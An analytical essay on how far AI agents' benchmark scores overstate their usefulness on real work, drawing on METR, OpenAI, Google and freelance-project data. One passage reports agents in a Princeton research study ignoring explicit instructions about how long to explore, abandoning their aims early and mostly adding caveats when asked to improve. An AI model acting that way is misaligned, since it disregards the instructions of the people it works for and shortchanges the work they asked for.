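Two results eight months apart are weak evidence of when agents will reach 50%. Extending a straight line through them gives March 2028 in percentage points and early 2027 in log-odds. Both projections depend on the equipment continuing to improve as well.

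### Why the two results are so far apart

Both benchmarks compare a model's work with a professional's, so the scoring rules alone probably don't explain the difference between 83% and 16%. The benchmarks differ more in the kinds of work they cover. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, product design, animation and audio, which require agents to use graphical programs, one of their weakest skills. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was still flawed.

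Whole projects are also harder to complete acceptably than single documents. Suppose a project has five independent parts and the client rejects it if any part is unacceptable. An agent that handles each part acceptably 70% of the time would complete about 17% of such projects (0.7⁵). An agent can therefore score high on separate tasks and still score low on projects made of similar tasks.

The low score is harder to interpret because the freelancer's own work sets the standard. Scale Labs doesn't report how often a second freelancer would produce something at least as good from the same brief. If that rate were 60%, the best agent would be at about a quarter of the human rate. Parity with experts is easier to define on GDPval, but GDPval measures which output an expert prefers, and a client may care more about avoiding an occasional serious error than about getting slightly better work on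 average.

Neither benchmark covers all that an employee's job involves. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with the client, and GDPval supplies the instructions and files. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal can change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

The time horizon assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents. 新智元 reports that this holds in programming but not reliably on the Remote Labor Index, which is the most awkward finding for forecasting. A single time horizon for freelance work in general would therefore mean little, however fast it grew.

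### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Programming allows a more direct check, because project maintainers routinely decide whether to accept other people's code. In August 2025 METR reported a small study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge. Typical faults included missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality.

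A larger METR study followed in March 2026. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, which it estimated by showing them human patches that the projects had accepted. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore didn't treat the rejections as a fixed limit on what the models could do.

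Rejection at review matters more for the 80% time horizon than for the 50% one. If maintainers accept the same share q of passing code at every task length, a model needs a pass rate of 0.8 / q to have 80% of its work accepted. With the curve from METR's original study and a steepness (β) of 0.86, the horizons shrink as follows.

| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | 50% horizon divided by | 80% horizon divided by |
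|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 1.8 | No horizon left |

If reviewers reject half of the code that passes tests, even a model that passes every test can't reach 80% acceptance on tasks of any length. But if the accepted share stays the same from one model to the next, each model's horizon shrinks by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. The gap between passing tests and producing usable work would grow only if that share fell.

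METR has also compared agents with human contributors by cost. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers have made 82 improvements that cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that people need about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each further 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would yield about 4%. With budgets of up to $10,000 each, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

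The project's maintainer thought he could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas, though many weren't very original. The agents also started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, which makes further improvements harder to find. The comparison is fairer to the agents on small budgets, where METR has repeatedly found that they do best. METR estimated that agents were the cheaper option only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

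### Tasks that need judgement

A maintainer can at least run the code before deciding whether to accept it. METR's November 2026 update included work that can't be checked this way. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

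Producing no useful designs is a poor result, but a model with some ability could also produce none in a small number of attempts. If METR had scored 20 designs, for example, a model that produced a useful one 14% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of producing none. METR also saw progress, rating recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being worth using.

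METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a checkable task that would take people weeks. It found them much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary. These findings were based partly on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

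A Princeton-led team tested judgement on a larger scale by giving agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, often after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. When asked to improve the work, the agents mostly added caveats.

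The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Two papers are also far too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. But the failures that the team found in the agents' logs, such as ignoring explicit instructions about how long to explore, don't depend on the reviewers' taste.

### What OpenAI and Google measured in their own research

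AI companies can observe models on thousands of real tasks because their researchers hand work to agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, was the first detailed account of such data. OpenAI used an AI classifier on the sessions to estimate how long a person would have needed for each task and to assess whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes.

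Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths. But a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can handle some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim allows for human direction, so it doesn't imply that the system can do several days' worth of a researcher's work unsupervised.

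In its November update, OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives averages for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

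Because of these differences, a change in what researchers delegate can look like a change in ability. If half of all tasks are monitoring and half are writing software for finished models, agents succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the rate rises to 63% with no improvement in the model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the rise. The success rate can also understate improvement, since people tend to give better models harder work.

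Agents that fail half the time can still be valuable to someone who checks their output. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey of 101 staff in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the agents. The same researchers still credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind the company's newest models. These stated preferences are weak evidence of a productivity gain, but they show that success without help is only one measure of usefulness.

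Google published the same type of chart with Gemini 4 Argon, covering a single period. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI was automating some components of Google's AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research from end to end.

### The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared both companies' data with the time horizons that benchmarks predict. He used a rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The index implies horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

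Naam's figure of 16 minutes is already higher than OpenAI's own data indicate, because he corrected for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says other reasonable corrections would not change his conclusions much.

Part of each gap comes from inferring a horizon instead of measuring it. Claude Mythos Preview has the longest 80% horizon on the version of METR's chart that Naam shows, at four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models would presumably do better, so their true ratio may be higher, but nobody has measured it on METR's original tasks.

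The definitions of human time differ too. METR's times mostly come from contractors who were new to the code, and on METR's own software they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take, which could mean an outsider or the researcher who wrote the request. This difference alone would cut the 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold if "a human" means the researcher, but would explain none of the gap if it means an outsider.

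Success also means something different in each case. METR scores its tasks automatically, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of other ways they are easier than real work: few of them punish mistakes or limit resources, and none involves other agents. A researcher at OpenAI may reject code that would have passed METR's checks. If researchers rejected one passing result in ten, the 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of 2.2.

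Multiplying that factor by 5 to 18 gives 11 to 40, a range that includes OpenAI's gap and ends just short of Google's. Differences in definition could therefore account for nearly everything Naam found. This is only a possibility, because the first factor comes from a few repairs to one organisation's software and the second from an assumed rejection rate.

Other differences suggest that the real gap is larger than 33-fold. On the Remote Labor Index, AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as human evaluators did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high. OpenAI's classifier could have a similar bias, although its task is easier because its input often includes the researcher's response. Leaving out uncertain cases would also raise the success rate if most of them were failures. Researchers are also unlikely to delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail.

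### A fixed gap or a growing one

A forecaster can correct for a gap of constant size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work lags the benchmark by about 20 months. On that trend, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% success in May 2028, and correcting for the gap would move the date to January 2030. If horizons doubled every seven months, the lag would be almost three years.

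Several findings support this reading. METR's original study found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Agents' success on freelance projects rose more than sixfold in eight months, from a very low starting rate. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the code and a steady rate of rejection at review would each produce a constant factor. Naam himself acknowledges that exponential growth closes a hundredfold gap in only seven doublings.

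He bases his stronger claim, that the gap is widening, on the slow growth of the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work. One plausible explanation is that developers can use automatic feedback to train models in mathematics and code, but hardly for choosing a research direction. Most benchmarks also need automatic scoring, so benchmark scores would improve faster than performance on the rest of the work. Lee expects measured and useful ability to diverge further as tasks grow to weeks or months, because even people's work is harder to judge at that length.

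OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check using the logistic curve from METR's method. If the shorter tasks are all treated as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, the curve can be fitted exactly to the two rates for each month. The fitted curve gives both horizons.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
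|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

Over those seven months, a horizon that doubles every four months would have grown 3.4-fold. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew 2.6-fold, so by that measure the gap widened by about 30%. The 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold, so by that measure the gap became 2.6 times as wide. The same four percentages can therefore support either reading.

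The 50% row is more reliable because it lies close to the data. The 80% row extends the curve down to tasks a tenth as long as those in the shorter group, and rounding alone could put the October value between 12 and 21 minutes and the March value between 9 and 17. The match with Naam's 16 minutes may be a coincidence, because he used fuller data and made corrections that this calculation leaves out. Still, his data also show slow growth at 80%.

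Both rows can be right if agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones. Failures on short tasks may come mostly from vague requests, missing context or broken tools, which a more capable model doesn't fix. OpenAI's models kept improving on benchmarks in the meantime, gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the capability index, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 for the frontier as a whole. The 50% row is the better guide for someone who checks every result, as OpenAI's researchers do, but the 80% row matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and for them the gap has probably grown.

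Another year of data would distinguish the readings more clearly. If the gap stays constant and the doubling time is four months, the 80% horizon would grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to just over two hours by October 2027. With a doubling time of 18 months, it would grow to 25 minutes. The comparison would be fair only if the tasks stayed similar, so companies would need to set aside a fixed sample of real tasks, including the short ones where the two horizons differ, and rerun it with each new model.

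Measuring human performance on the companies' tasks would test the explanation based on definitions. Contractors could time themselves on a random sample of the tasks, and the researchers who requested the work could judge the agents' and contractors' results without knowing which was which. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, a three-hour task would take them 15 to 54 hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to Lee. At that rate, one attempt at each of 50 such tasks would cost between $37,500 and $135,000. OpenAI's heaviest users run up about that much in agent costs within two to six days, at the company's list prices. Letting outsiders work on unreleased research code would be harder than paying them.
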